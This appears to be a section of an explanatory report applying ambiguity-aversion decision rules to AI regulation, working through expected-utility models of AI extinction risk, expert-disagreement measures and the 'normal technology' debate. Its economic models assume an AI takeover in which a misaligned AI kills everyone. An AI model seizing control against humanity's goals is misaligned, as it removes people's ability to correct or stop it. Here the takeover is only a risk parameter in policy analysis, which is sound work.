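In most of the climate calculations, ambiguity aversion favoured deeper emission cuts because the camps disagreed less as emissions fell. In the AI case, tightening from light to targeted rules reduces the variance of the camps' figures from 689 to 150, but strict rules, which reduce one disputed danger and increase another, raise it to 217. The control camp's figure is the lowest under light and targeted rules but the highest under strict rules, where the power camp's is the lowest.

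Ambiguity aversion can therefore lead to looser rules. If the ministry gives the control camp 70% of the weight and the other two camps 15% each, strict rules average 53.3 and targeted rules 51.8, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses strict rules. In the smooth ambiguity model with *k* = 0.05, the certainty equivalents are 48.1 for strict rules and 49.4 for targeted rules, so the ministry chooses targeted rules.

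If the control camp's weight is between 23% and 67% and the other two camps share the rest equally, an expected-utility maximiser chooses targeted rules. At *k* = 0.05 the range widens to between 5% and 73%, because the camps disagree least about targeted rules.

The ministry might also be able to choose a policy between targeted and strict rules. If the figures change linearly between the two, a ministry using the worst-case rule would move 30% of the way from targeted to strict rules, where the control and power camps both expect 49.5. A government that already had strict rules would loosen them to the same point.

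### Calculations that use expected utility

Economists do not seem to have published a worked application of the worst-case rule, the alpha rule or the smooth ambiguity model to AI regulation. The closest is a line in Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, which writes out the worst-case rule for an AI catastrophe, with a question mark, but doesn't solve it. The slides are dated 2023, although they discuss a 2025 paper.

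Lawyers have used the idea without the mathematics. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", a worst-case principle for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities, and concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. The principle gives less guidance if regulation could itself cause a catastrophe, as the power camp believes.

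The existing calculations use expected utility. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what risk of extinction a planner would accept in return for faster growth. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. With one, it grows at up to 40% a year if the AI's goals match humanity's, and everyone dies at once if they don't. Let *W*₀ be the total discounted utility of slow growth and *W*ₐ that of fast growth, and let extinction count as zero. The planner accepts a takeover if (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ exceeds *W*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

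*p** = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

The table gives this risk when AI would raise growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner treat a risk aversion of 1.5 as realistic. Their table and discussion give the acceptable risk as 0.28%, though one passage prints it as 0.0028%. The acceptable risk falls sharply because utility has a ceiling once risk aversion exceeds 1, and people already close to that ceiling have little to gain from growth.

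How close people are to the maximum utility depends on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which gives them more than 99% of the maximum utility when risk aversion is 1.5. If they consumed only 47 times that level, the acceptable risk would be about 9% instead of 0.28%, a roughly thirtyfold change from an assumption that has nothing to do with AI.

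In the same model, disagreement between experts matters only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit. The final medians of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptical and concerned groups were 0.12% and 20%. These are for a catastrophe by 2100, not for extinction at the moment of takeover, so the comparison is only illustrative. With a risk aversion of 1, both groups would accept a takeover, and with 2, both would reject it. With 1.5, the sceptical group would accept it and the concerned group would reject it. An expected-utility maximiser with that risk aversion would reject the takeover if she gave the concerned group more than 0.8% of the weight, so ambiguity aversion could change her decision only if she gave that group less.

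Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, but a high willingness to pay supports more spending only if the spending reduces the risk.

In the basic case of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million random draws of the assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third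 of the draws.

These results, from the March 2025 version, appear to contain a units error. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American. Spending it all would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than later ones, but even those return less than half their cost. The model seems to express the value of a life in years of consumption while counting ten years of spending as one. With both in the same units, the optimal spending is zero in the basic case and 15.8% when the risk is 10%.

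In the corrected version, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% would justify no spending, while the concerned group's estimate of 20% would justify spending about 23% of GDP a year. Giving the two estimates equal weight would justify about 16%, and the worst-case rule would justify 23%. Ambiguity aversion does favour more precaution in this model, because everyone agrees that spending reduces the danger and nobody thinks it creates another danger.

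Lashkari questions whether a government can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. He also lists concentrated economic and political power among the possible catastrophes that kill nobody. If a safety measure slows development or puts it in fewer hands, the power camp's objection applies again, and taking more precautions may no longer be the cautious choice.

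### Belief and plausibility

Each of these calculations needs a probability of catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. He proposes two further measures and explains them with a die.

You have seen only three of the die's six sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know that one side in six has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are certain not to, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen.

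For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would ask each expert how strong the evidence is for it (*C*) and against it (*N*), and count the rest as ignorance (*I*), so that the three add up to one. Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean that *C* is 25% and *N* is 75%, with no ignorance. She might also mean that *C* is 0.1% and *N* is 0.3%, with ignorance about the remaining 99.6%. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, but a ministry given only the 25% figure could not distinguish them.

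The difficulty comes when the ministry combines several experts' estimates. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they are evidence against, the two experts partly contradict each other, and the analyst needs a rule for handling the conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining weights.

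| How the analyst treats the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for members of the same AI camp. Lohn suggests a different method, which works much like averaging, for experts who have read the same material. He acknowledges that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

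The brief contains no rule for choosing a policy, but the alpha rule could supply one. *Feeling Optimistic?* (2023), a paper on how machines should plan, combines the two ideas, though there a higher alpha means more optimism. With alpha as the weight on the worst case, a ministry could act on a probability of

(1 − *α*) × belief + *α* × plausibility.

This method is only rough because, as Lohn warns, belief and plausibility do not always bound the probability when experts conflict. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 points and a regulation that prevents it costs 25. The ministry regulates whatever its alpha with the figures in the table's first row, never regulates with those in the last row, and regulates if alpha is above 0.76 with Yager's rule. The analyst's interpretation of what the experts left unsaid can therefore matter more than the ministry's attitude to ambiguity.

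### Policies that suit rival views of AI

A ministry could also look for policies that work reasonably well whichever camp is right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in a 2025 essay. They see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve society's resilience and promote the spread of AI.

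*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute piece defending the essay, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint and fails if anyone gets past it, while resilience spreads defences across society. The piece warns that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures.

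Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, according to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay. They would make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy.

The ministry in the example could also consider a resilience programme, which the control camp rates at 30, the ordinary-harms camp at 80 and the power camp at 72. Every camp rates it at least as highly as light rules (20, 80 and 70), so the ministry can prefer it to light rules without choosing weights or a value for alpha.

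The comparison with targeted rules (45, 75 and 60) is harder because the resilience programme has a slightly higher average, 60.7 against 60, but the worst-case rule favours targeted rules. The choice depends on the control camp's figure for resilience. If it were 45 or more, every camp would rate resilience at least as highly as targeted rules. People who expect AI to far exceed human abilities have reason to doubt that the figure is that high, because defences that stop human criminals may not stop such a system.

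*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, but on the grounds that AI isn't normal. It argues that if adversaries are rapidly improving their means of attack, the West must not slow down its defences and must keep control over the direction of the technology. It also rejects the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual, since they may be gradual only at first.

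The two sides therefore share some conclusions for nearly opposite reasons, and they may disagree when a government has to choose between specific laws. A government that wants the West to keep control might restrict who can obtain advanced AI, which is close to the nonproliferation that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. A ministry should ask both sides what they expect each law to achieve, as well as whether they favour resilience.

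Another critic, Thompson, found the essay useful on economic effects but was unconvinced about safety, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. This distinction is reasonable because slow adoption by ordinary firms would delay the effect on jobs, but a catastrophe might need only one user or system.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Such people would give the other side almost no weight, so the ministry can't expect the camps to agree on weights. They may more easily agree on a policy that none of them considers disastrous. Some laws may not require even that much agreement. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

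### What carries over from climate economics

The ministry can again publish the values at which its choice changes. Without ambiguity aversion, its choice changes at weights of 23% and 67% on the control camp.

It can also remove each camp in turn and show the result. This test matters more for AI than for climate sensitivity because AI has no established collection of models to start from, and because removing either the control camp or the power camp can reverse the direction of the change.

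Separating beliefs from attitudes also applies to AI policy, where public argument often mixes the two. An expert who says "20%" may be reporting a forecast, the strength of her evidence or her alarm. The ministry should ask for the forecast and the evidence separately, then choose its own level of ambiguity aversion. Blanchet and colleagues used the alpha rule for earthquakes partly because it needs no weights on the priors. That is attractive for AI too, although the rule still leaves out any camp between the two extremes.

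Ambiguity-aversion coefficients from climate economics do not carry over to AI policy. Economists derived them from hypothetical bets on economic growth or from financial returns, neither of which involves extinction. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 100. A camp with 1% of the weight thinks a policy has a 99% chance of causing extinction, so it scores the policy 1, while everyone else scores it 100. The weighted average is 99. With a constant relative ambiguity aversion of 10, the representative value in Millner and colleagues' climate study, the certainty equivalent is 1.7, so the 1% camp's score almost entirely determines the result. The same coefficient barely changed the results with DICE's mild damages. With the exponential function and *k* = 0.05, the certainty equivalent is 82.

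Weighting all views equally because no one knows which is right also does not carry over from climate policy to AI. The practice was already questionable in climate policy, but there the ministry could at least count published models. For AI, it has to decide what counts as a camp. If it splits the ordinary-harms camp into separate camps for fraud, accidents and jobs, all with the same figures, light rules and targeted rules tie at 66. If it adds a fourth camp with those figures, light rules win, even though the experts' views are unchanged.
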